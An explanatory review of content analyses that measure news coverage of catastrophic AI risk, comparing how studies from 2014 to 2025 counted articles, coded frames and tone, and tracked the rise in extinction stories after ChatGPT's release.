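# Content analyses of news coverage of AI risk before and after ChatGPT

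## What do content analyses of AI risk news measure?

In a content analysis, researchers sort texts such as articles, broadcasts or advertisements into categories under written rules, count them, and compare the categories statistically. Riffe, Lacy and Fico (2005), in *Analyzing Media Messages*, give an early example from the late 1940s, when Harold Lasswell's team studied sixty years of editorials in five prestigious newspapers and found that their language had grown more nationalistic. The method depends on repeatability, so the rules should lead different coders to the same result, as Lacy, Watson and colleagues stress in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (2015).

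Researchers have applied content analysis to news about artificial intelligence since the 2010s. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, note that most of these studies map general coverage, by topic or by how positive it sounds, and that few deal with risk directly. Fewer still focus on catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction. Because all of these studies measure coverage, a rise in articles about extinction is evidence about newsrooms and the people they quote, but it does not show whether the danger has grown.

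### From a question to a count

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, asked whether the language of AI news changed after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They took the 25 most visited English-language news sites, dropped those that require a subscription, and kept 18, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Their results therefore don't cover subscription outlets such as The New York Times, the main source for many earlier studies.

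The team then searched each site through Google for three keywords (AI, ChatGPT and machine learning), covering 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and retrieved 15,539 articles. The researchers removed 132 articles in other languages, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 whose body text never mentioned AI. This left a corpus of 6,055 articles, on which every later percentage depends. Of these, 5,846 mentioned AI and the rest mentioned only ChatGPT.

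Other teams select articles differently. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*, studied news about AI that screens for or diagnoses disease. They excluded articles that mentioned such tools only in passing, and kept 136 of 1,017 search results. They had also sampled six random dates for each day of the week, so that weekly patterns in news coverage would not skew the results. Allaham and colleagues began with 921,057 links from outlets in six countries, obtained the text of 31,252 articles, and kept the 12,385 that reported at least one negative effect of AI. Their final corpus is therefore news about AI risk, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues studied AI news of every kind. Search terms also differ, and a broad list can bring in articles about driverless cars and virtual reality as well as chatbots.

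Researchers must then choose a unit of analysis, the piece of text they code. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins coded headlines in their study of 671 British news items, while Frost and Carter coded whole articles. Ryazanov and colleagues coded sentences and found 49,120 that mentioned AI. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to summarise each harm in a separate sentence, which gave them 36,793 harms, about three per article.

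A study's results can depend on whether it codes headlines, sentences or whole articles. Suppose a long article about chatbots in schools ends with one researcher's remark that AI might wipe out humanity. A study of headlines would miss the remark. A study of sentences would record one sentence about extinction among perhaps forty about AI. A study of articles would count the whole piece if any mention of extinction were enough, but not if extinction had to be the main theme.

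The next step is coding, which means sorting texts into categories according to a set of written rules called a codebook. The coders may be people, a list of alarming words, or software, and a team normally checks that its coders agree more often than they would by chance. Ryazanov and colleagues used both software and people. A program first labelled all 49,120 sentences, and two people then read 400 of those that touched on danger and decided whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

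When software searches for or codes articles, researchers compare its results with human judgments of the same texts. Precision is the proportion of flagged articles that are relevant, and recall is the proportion of relevant articles that the software flags. If a corpus holds 80 articles about catastrophe and a program flags 50 articles, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and it is low whenever either one is low.

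The last step is to compare coverage over time. Ryazanov and colleagues compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), sorts articles into short-term risk, long-term risk and no risk, and plots the running total of each. Running totals never fall, so the steepness of each line shows how frequently those articles appeared.

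### Volume and share

Volume is the number of articles on a subject in a given period. Share is the proportion of articles in a stated set that have a given feature. Volume and share can move in opposite directions, as can two shares with different denominators. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All news articles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 20,000 |
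| Articles about any AI risk | 200 | 1,000 |
| Articles about AI catastrophe | 20 | 200 |
| Catastrophe as a share of AI news | 2% | 1% |
| Catastrophe as a share of AI risk news | 10% | 20% |
| Catastrophe as a share of all news | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The number of articles about AI catastrophe has risen tenfold. Their share of all AI news has halved, because coverage of product launches, stock prices and school homework grew faster, while their share of AI risk news has doubled. A report of any one of these changes would be accurate, but readers could not tell which change it described without knowing the denominator.

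In the corpus that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, mentions of AI's more extreme possibilities grew roughly in line with AI coverage as a whole. The corpus averaged 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, rose from 15 in the whole period before ChatGPT to 100 in the period after, but their share stayed at about 1.9%. Language about catastrophes of any kind rose from 65 occurrences to 442. Its share of everything the program labelled fell from 0.13% to 0.12%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

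Ryazanov and colleagues point out that when a theme's share of AI coverage falls, someone who reads only AI news will meet it less often, but someone who reads the news at random may meet it far more often because there is so much more AI coverage. The number of articles is the better measure of how visible catastrophic risk became, while its share of AI coverage better reflects what journalists chose to emphasise when writing about AI.

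### Danger, negative tone and extinction

Tone, also called sentiment or valence, is how favourable, unfavourable or fearful an article's language is. According to Lacy and colleagues, tone is harder to code than topic because it depends more on what words connote. It is also a poor guide to an article's subject. A review that calls a chatbot dull and overpriced is negative but describes no danger, while a news agency may report in neutral language that ministers will meet to discuss human extinction.

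Ryazanov and colleagues measured danger, which is a wider category than extinction. They used semantic frames, the types of situation that words evoke, as listed in a database called FrameNet. They chose 19 that relate to danger, including Warning, Being at risk, Theft, Weapon and Predicament. One of their examples, the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", evokes the Warning frame but has nothing to do with extinction. The word "problem" accounts for 82% of the Predicament cases. A rise in a measure like this may come from coverage of fraud, cheating in exams or the death of civilisation, and only a closer reading can separate them.

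An article can mention extinction without warning about it. Goudarzi (2023), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 30 May 2023, quoted in full a new statement by AI researchers and executives on the risk of extinction. The article then suggested that the loudest voices might not be describing the technology's present abilities clearly, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract from data theft and energy use. A search for "extinction" would count this article, and sentiment analysis would probably score it as negative. Neither measure would show that the writer doubts the extinction story, and a study that counted the article as a warning would misclassify it.

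### Frames

Researchers use news frames, which are different from semantic frames, to capture what an article argues. Many of them use the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which says that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and support for the other side as the remedy.

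The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) has the same four parts. The problem is powerful AI that nobody can reliably control, and the cause is a race between laboratories. The moral judgement is that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about such AI for everyone. The remedy is a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Bender's reply shares almost none of this. She sees the problem as what companies already do, and she counts talk of monsters as part of that problem.

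A text need not contain all four parts. In the single sentence of the May 2023 extinction statement, the signatories identify a problem and call for making it a global priority, but don't mention causes or blame. Frost and Carter coded any passage that contained at least one of the four parts and assigned it to one or more of eight existing science frames. One of these, "Pandora's box", covers possible catastrophe and uncontrolled consequences, and appeared in 6 of their 136 articles.

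Entman also criticized coders for often giving every positive or negative statement equal weight, when a headline plainly matters more than a clause in the nineteenth paragraph. The same criticism applies to much automated work on AI news, where researchers may be tempted to simply count statements because there is so much text.

### Where catastrophe ends and other harms begin

The pause letter asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. News reports often repeat such lists. A coder who may give each article only one label has to choose one of these risks, while a coder who may give several will record the same article under misinformation, employment and catastrophe. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks,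 distinguishes more clearly between immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, and the risk that future AIs threaten human existence.

Two studies by the same three researchers categorise existential risk differently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 27 countries, has a separate category for existential risk, defined as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The six-country study uses seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published risk classifications. One of these, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes extinction and loss of control along with chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Both studies cover January 2022 to October 2024, but only the 27-country study's categories allow a separate figure for existential risk.

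Even that figure covers less than catastrophic risk as a whole. In the 27-country scheme, help with building chemical or biological weapons counts as "content safety", alongside hate speech and sexual images, so an article about an engineered pandemic that kills millions could fall outside the existential category. The figure is best read as a count of stories about extinction, collapse and loss of control.

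### Events that the studies refer to

- **July 2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines far more capable than people could escape human control.
- **December 2014:** The physicist Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, having published a similar warning in The Independent in May.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
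- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause. Its letter carries the date 22 March, but the news coverage came a week later: Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it in Fortune on 29 March.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and speaks publicly about the dangers of AI, the subject of DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), published on 2 May.
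- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, which ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signs it, as do the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

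## How did the press cover the superintelligence warnings of 2014 to 2018?

Between 2014 and 2018, newspapers repeatedly quoted Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom warning that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. But researchers who sampled AI news from the period found that most of it was about companies, products and research. Worry about losing control of AI grew, but from a very low level. These findings are the baseline for judging what changed after ChatGPT, and most of the data come from one newspaper, The New York Times.

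### How the warnings reached the newspapers

In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that combined "existential risk" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017. She then narrowed the search to British newspapers and used the roughly 200 results to trace who brought the subject into the press.

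The earliest article appeared in The Daily Telegraph in October 2007 and was about a BBC series on the future, in which the physicist Michio Kaku promised mastery over nature and Bostrom was a guest. In 2012 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". Rees and the centre then dominated British discussion of the subject for some time.

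Hawking joined the public warnings on 1 May 2014, when The Independent published an article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, the four warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Musk tweeted the same year that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a remark that *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of arguments about AI risk, lists among the early public warnings. Nerlich finds Musk named increasingly often alongside Rees and Bostrom from 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, though that is one writer's impression and not a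 count.

Musk and Hawking also signed open letters, which covered different subjects. In January 2015, a month after Hawking's BBC interview, ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* reported one from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories asked researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists later called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nerlich places the weapons letter at the start of 2015, but the Sunday Times report she cites is from 2 August. Newspapers often conflated the danger of weapons that pick their own targets with that of a superintelligence nobody can control. When Musk joined another call for a weapons ban in August 2017, The Guardian's report also repeated his view that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat.

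Some researchers have questioned whether the press quoted the right people. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) describes a series of warnings from 2014 to 2018 by "prestigious" figures who were experts in other fields but whose knowledge of AI was doubtful. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names Hawking and Musk and argues that they influenced policy debate. The criticism fits those two better than it fits Russell, who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook. It also leaves out Nigel Shadbolt, an AI researcher who argued in The Guardian in January 2015 that simple programs running at large scale could be an existential risk without being intelligent. Nerlich calls his a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist discussion.

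Her 200 British articles span almost sixteen years, which is about a dozen a year for the whole national press, and she gives no separate figure for 2014 to 2018. The search phrase would also miss a report that quoted only Hawking on the end of the human race or Musk on an existential "threat", yet it would catch an article about the Cambridge centre that was mostly about pandemics and mentioned AI once. The search is therefore better for tracing the phrase and the people who used it than for measuring how much the press wrote about catastrophe.

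### How much AI news was there?

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article that The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose paragraphs over sentences because a sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and over whole articles because a hurried reader may miss the relevant passage.

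Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read each paragraph. They rated on five-point scales how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the paragraphs with low relevance scores and calculated the share of the newspaper's articles each year that contained any of the remaining paragraphs.

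That share fell during the "AI winter", a slump in the field that began in 1987, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It climbed steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear but mention advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, where AI scientists had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. The rise began more than four years before Hawking's article in The Independent.

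For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to 16 September 2018. They report a total of 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The New York Times published 1,475, more than half of either total. They drew a random sample of 399 articles, in proportion to the number from each newspaper and each year, and three graduate students coded each article as a whole.

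The sample is proportional, so it reflects the growth in coverage, with 10 articles from 2014 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. Roughly four fifths of the articles date from 2016 or later and four are from 2009, so percentages for "2009 to 2018" mostly describe the last three years. Coverage also grew outside the United States. In their review of earlier research, Ryazanov and colleagues cite an Austrian study in which about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018.

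These figures are for AI news in general, which grew so much that the number of articles about catastrophe would probably have risen even if journalists had become no more interested in it.

### Optimism and pessimism

Coverage stayed mostly optimistic while the warnings circulated. Fast and Horvitz classed an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale and pessimistic if it was below. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years they studied. In the caption to their graph, they write that the two "remained balanced", which probably means that the ratio held steady.

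By this measure, a report on a breakthrough in deep learning would count as optimistic because the technology was advancing, even though the same breakthrough might alarm someone who had read Bostrom. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

Chuan and colleagues report that 52.9% of the articles in their sample mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% at least one risk, and they conclude that newspapers discussed benefits more often. In their cross-tabulation, however, 195 articles mentioned benefits and 188 mentioned risks, or 48.9% and 47.1%, so it seems safer to say that American newspapers mentioned the two about equally often. The number of negative articles rose after 2015, especially in 2018, but so did the number of articles of every kind.

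Most other researchers who studied these years found that coverage was favourable. Ryazanov and colleagues count Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, who studied British outlets, among them. It is less clear whether the tone worsened over time, and the sentiment scores from Garvey and Maskal and from Nguyen and Hekman have not settled the question.

### Loss of control, threats and Pandora's box

Fast and Horvitz measured catastrophic risk separately from other concerns, in a category for loss of control of powerful AI systems. They illustrated it with Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Over thirty years they found only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. Because this is a share of AI articles, the overall growth in AI news can't explain the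 increase.

The figure of 231 mentions of loss of control is probably somewhat too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of three workers marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military applications, by rereading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked. Precision was 0.81. Requiring two votes raised it to 1.00 but lost 41% of the correct paragraphs. They also report a recall of 1.00 for the one-vote rule, but they did not look for paragraphs that all three workers had missed, so the result could not have been lower. If the rule was equally precise for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. It may have been less precise, because a robotic soldier is easier to recognise than a loss of control.

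Hawking, Musk and Bostrom added to a worry that the newspaper had already been reporting. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 example in which computer scientists debate limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control, and a 2015 example that names Musk and Hawking. "Doomsday" is also among the newspaper's subject keywords most associated with AI for 2010 to 2015, along with "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "e-learning", though a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify. As a check, they trained a classifier on the coded paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of losing control followed a similar trend. Reddit users discuss the news, so the two trends are not independent. The data also end in mid-2016, halfway through the period of the warnings.

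Chuan and colleagues, who cover the later years, assigned each article one main topic and separately noted any risks or benefits it mentioned. Their figures, regrouped here, show where risk came up.

| Main topic | Articles | Share of the 399 | Articles that mention any risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 | 35.8% | 46 |
| Science and technology | 96 | 24.1% | 52 |
| Politics and policy | 49 | 12.3% | 24 |
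| Threats | 34 | 8.5% | 30 |
| Ethics | 25 | 6.3% | 18 |
| Science fiction | 15 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Education | 15 | 3.8% | 5 |
| Entertainment | 13 | 3.3% | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 2.3% | 1 |

Threats were the main topic of about one article in twelve. More than half of the articles that mentioned a risk were mainly about business or technology, so readers usually met AI risk in a story about something else. Half of the 34 threat articles also described benefits. Chuan and colleagues do not say how strictly their coders interpreted "threat", and some of these articles may concern dangers far short of catastrophe. Threats were a more common topic in 2018 than in any earlier year.

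The coders used a more detailed list for risks, partly taken from earlier studies of technology news. It included threats to human existence, "Pandora's box", meaning risks that nobody can foresee, and "run-away-train", which suggests a technology that nobody can stop. The coders also scored how specifically each article described a risk, on a three-point scale. Journalists were vague about existential threats, runaway trains and unforeseeable risks. They were more concrete about misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings, and on average described all five more specifically than any benefit. Shortcomings, job losses and privacy were also the most common risks. Chuan and colleagues give no exact number for existential threats, so their study has no share for extinction to compare with later ones.

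Researchers use the label "Pandora's box" for different things. In Frost and Carter's study of medical AI, it covered possible catastrophe. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, combines Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and runaway science in one frame. That frame and "social progress" were the two most common, yet most of the stories portrayed AI positively. The frame could be this common despite the low figure of 8.5% for threats, because a frame that broad can take in any worry about unintended consequences, and an article can use it in passing while its main topic is a new product.

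### Which ethical issues appeared?

In *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) looked only at news about the ethics of AI. On 11 October 2018 they searched a version of the Nexis database for articles in which a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" appeared within two words of "moral", "ethics" or a related word. The search covered 2013 onwards and returned 903 results. Removing duplicates left 479, and excluding broadcast transcripts, web pages without full text, tangential articles and articles about fiction left 254. None of these was from 2013, and just over half were from 2018.

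The most common issue, in 57 articles, was prejudice, such as software that learns to discriminate from past hiring decisions. Privacy followed with 55, transparency with 45 and job losses or other economic effects with 39. Weaponisation came seventh, with 29. Extinction was not among the ten most common issues. The articles dealt with life and death mostly in connection with military AI.

Ouchchy and colleagues grouped their 75 issues under broader headings. More than half of all the issues they recorded fall under "undesired results", whose subheadings include "control of AI" and "protecting humans from AI". This heading could easily mislead, because the second subheading suggests killer robots but includes privacy. They give no separate total for control.

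The researchers judged 173 of the articles balanced or neutral, 55 critical and 26 enthusiastic. An article was critical only if it discussed drawbacks and no benefits, so a long warning about superintelligence that also mentioned better medicine would count as balanced. They concluded that coverage of AI ethics was fairly realistic but shallow. Only 28 articles drew on any ethical theory or set of principles. Eight mentioned utilitarianism, and seven mentioned the "three laws of robotics" from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an interview with the three researchers, Coin said the mentions of Asimov's laws had struck him because the laws are not a formal ethical framework and are of little use for real systems.

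The study's results look so practical partly because of how the team chose the articles. A report of Hawking's warning could enter the sample only if it used "AI" next to a word about ethics, and the team removed articles about fiction, which were the most likely to mention Skynet. The study is good evidence that journalists who wrote about AI ethics wrote mostly about bias and privacy, but it can't show whether bias received more attention than extinction in AI news as a whole.

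### Did killer robots dominate the decade?

*Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2015), a master's thesis, gives some support to many people's memory that the AI news of these years was mostly killer-robot stories. Jones collected 340 articles from 2014 from the websites of The New York Times, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and the Toronto Star. The headlines include "Beware killer robots" and "Is this the way the world ends", and articles of this sort almost always mentioned *The Terminator*. The most common frame was competition, which used the language of war to describe autonomous weapons, rivalry with China and job losses.

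However, Jones did not set out to measure how common such stories were. He analyzed 105 "content rich" articles, chosen because they argued at length about AI's good or bad outcomes. He set aside 111 others as not relevant and 88 as relevant but too thin. His findings therefore describe only about a third of the usable articles, the ones where one would most expect to find doomsday stories. He also worked alone and did not publish counts of his frames.

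His examples show how loosely newspapers used the idea of a dangerous robot. A June 2014 New York Times article reported that robots had caused at least 33 workplace deaths and injuries in the United States over thirty years. These were industrial accidents, and another newspaper attributed most of the deaths to human error. Robots had been frightening long before Bostrom's book. Fast and Horvitz found that in abstracts of New York Times articles from the 1950s, the word "robot" mostly referred to military technology, especially guided missiles.

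Where researchers did count, killer robots appeared in far less than half of the coverage. Chuan and colleagues placed 49 of 399 articles under threats or science fiction, so at most 12% could have been mainly about killer robots. Even in ethics coverage, where weapons were a natural subject, Ouchchy and colleagues found autonomous weapons in 30 articles and self-driving vehicles in 53. In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) used software to sort New York Times and Washington Post articles on AI and automation from 1985 to 2020 by topic, and found that work, art and education were the most prominent.

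The popular memory of this coverage may be more accurate about its pictures than its subjects. Jones struggled to find an article without a reference to a film, and sometimes the reference was only in the photograph. Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Ouchchy and colleagues all coded text. Their coders would have recorded a report on a software company as a business story even if the newspaper printed a picture of the Terminator above it, though many readers would have remembered the picture.

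## How much did news of catastrophic AI risk rise in 2023, and did the rise last?

News that AI might wipe out humanity or escape human control became much more common in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a month-by-month count of it, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The counts that continue beyond 2023 cover something broader, either all news about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) or AI news that contains any word for risk. Both were still high in 2025. Commentators agree that the wave of extinction stories in September 2026 was large, but their impressions are the only evidence of its size.

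### ChatGPT coverage took off two months after launch

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tracked news about ChatGPT over its first six months and published the charts in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, an article in Columbia Journalism Review. Its data on online news came from Media Cloud, a searchable database of articles. ChatGPT had over a million users within days, but news sites began to cover it heavily only in January and February 2023. Around that time, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot based on ChatGPT to Bing, and Google announced a rival, Bard.

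The figures in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), a study of news headlines about ChatGPT and AI, fit this delay. The researchers collected 173 headlines from the last eight days of November 2022, 748 from December and 2,716 from February. They describe the total as roughly doubling from month to month, but the daily average rose only from about 22 headlines in late November to 24 in December, before reaching 97 in February.

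Television coverage followed a similar pattern. The Tow Center found stories about chatbots nearly every day from early 2023, using data from the GDELT Project, which offers access to an archive of TV news. The business channel CNBC ran the most, and CNN and Fox News ran more than MSNBC. After six months, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked, and far more than virtual reality or deepfakes. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested that journalists were so interested partly because ChatGPT affected their own work.

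These charts count coverage of ChatGPT, not of catastrophic risk, although the Tow Center's article criticizes alarmist headlines and quotes one in which a "godfather of AI" warns that AI could kill humans. Coverage of ChatGPT also surged earlier than coverage of catastrophic risk. It was climbing steeply by February, while newspapers did not cover the pause letter until the end of March.

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Tow Center that he expected AI news to follow a common cycle. News about a new technology, he said, often begins with promises, then splits into predictions of apocalypse and utopia, and after a few months settles into calmer reporting on real effects. If he was right, extinction stories should have faded by about the end of 2023.

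### Counts of catastrophe in 2023

More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter in March 2023, and more than 350 researchers and executives signed the extinction statement on 30 May, according to Goudarzi. Hinton left Google between the two. To measure how these events affected the news, a researcher would need weekly counts of articles about extinction or loss of control, from well before March to well after May.

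Four published counts partly answer this question. In *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, published in The Conversation, Erik Bleich and Christopher Star counted newspaper articles about the apocalypse. Nerlich searched for the phrase "existential risk". The other two counts continue beyond 2023 but cover broader subjects. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) counted online news about generative AI for the European Commission and the European Parliament. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) counted Wall Street Journal articles that mention both AI and risk.

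| Source | Search | Outlets and dates | Rise | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation | "Apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", in articles that mention AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, 1980 to 2023 | AI almost absent until 2015; ahead of nuclear war in 2023 for the first time | Ends in December 2023 |
| Nerlich | "Existential risk" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | English-language news in Nexis, 2005 to 8 June 2023 | Over 2,000 articles in total, with no monthly figures | Ends nine days after the extinction statement |
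| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Generative AI | Mainstream online news worldwide, January 2022 to July 2025 | Under 1,000 articles a month in 2022; a twelvefold increase by June 2023 | Nearly halved by March 2025 |
| Shen | At least one of 33 AI terms and one of 139 risk terms | The Wall Street Journal, 2016 to 2025 | 0.31% of all articles in 2016, with a sharp increase after 2022 | 7.70% of all articles in 2025 |

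The apocalypse count is the best evidence that coverage changed in 2023, because Bleich and Star searched 44 years of the same three newspapers for the same words. They removed articles centred on religion or entertainment, which left 9,380. But they report the 2023 result only as a ranking, so AI could have overtaken nuclear war with a modest rise if nuclear stories had become less common. The count might also include a column about an "apocalypse" for office jobs and miss a report on the extinction statement, which doesn't contain the word.

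Nerlich's search could miss the same report, because the statement doesn't contain the phrase "existential risk" either. She searched for "existential risk" AND AI OR "artificial intelligence". The database can't have returned every article about artificial intelligence, although the lack of brackets allows that interpretation, because Chuan and colleagues found more than 2,000 such articles in five American newspapers alone.

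She ran the search on a day when many newspapers were reporting a warning from an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Her data therefore stop in the middle of the surge. She writes that talk of existential risk "explodes" in 2023. The roughly 200 British articles she worked from give her good reason to say so, but she judged this by reading them rather than by counting articles month by month.

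Ryazanov and colleagues come closest to providing a before-and-after figure. Their count of language about catastrophes of every kind rose almost sevenfold after ChatGPT's release, about as fast as their count of AI articles. The count ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all coverage of the statement.

Swedish newspapers changed less. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, coders found that articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased most from January 2023. Articles about long-term risk increased only modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk. One article about long-term risk accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that ChatGPT was only a small step from artificial general intelligence.

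Coverage may have been at its heaviest in June 2023, but there are only impressions of that month, no counts. A writer for Columbia Journalism Review observed that month that dire warnings about AI had "become more common of late". Techdirt's *2023*, a critical review of the year, describes a "headline competition" that led up to Time magazine's cover of 12 June, "The End of Humanity". Both accounts are plausible, and Time would hardly have chosen that cover a year earlier. But one cover can't show whether extinction appeared in one in ten AI articles that month or one in a hundred.

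### Did coverage fall back?

News coverage of generative AI declined from its peak but stayed far above its 2022 level. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 articles a month in 2022, so that year accounts for fewer than 12,000 of their 293,729 articles, and the other 31 months must have averaged more than 9,000 each. They write that coverage had nearly halved by March 2025, but they don't name the month they compared it with. If it was June 2023, coverage in March 2025 was still about six times as heavy as in 2022. They also tracked sites that fact-checkers or European officials had linked to false information, and coverage there followed a similar pattern. It rose from under 20 articles a month to ten times as many in June 2023, then fell to less than half that number by March 2025.

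So coverage fell, as Simon expected, but over nearly two years rather than a few months. But his prediction was mainly about extreme claims, and total volume is a poor test of it, because news about new chatbots could have kept the total high even if extinction stories had vanished by the autumn of 2023.

Coverage of the Bletchley summit would have been a good test of whether the rise lasted. In November 2023 Sunak brought governments and AI companies together at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, including the risk of losing control of AI. Nerlich's most recent British headline, from The Times in June, was already about American plans to attend. Yet the main peaks that Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list are in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. The summit may have been a small story compared with the release of new products, or journalists may have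 covered it heavily but written about "frontier AI" and "AI safety", which a search for generative AI could easily miss. Counting the articles that mention both the summit and extinction would settle the question, but none of these researchers did so.

In the Wall Street Journal, by contrast, the share of articles that mention both AI and risk was about 25 times as high in 2025 as in 2016. Much of that growth probably has little to do with fear of AI. Shen's list of risk terms includes words like "uncertainty", "fear" and "crisis", which are common in a financial newspaper, and they can appear anywhere in an article that mentions AI. An article on a chipmaker's share price during a banking crisis could qualify. As more business stories mentioned AI, the share would have risen even if nobody at the newspaper had become more worried about it.

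Shen checked for this problem. She used a topic model, a program that groups articles by the words they have in common, to divide the corpus into 18 topics, and then reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each. She dropped four topics, including one in which none of the 20 articles discussed harm from AI, and compared the rest with the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. None of the 14 matched the category that includes loss of control. The Journal did publish such stories, and she quotes the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". There were probably too few of them, or they were too scattered among other subjects, to form their own topic.

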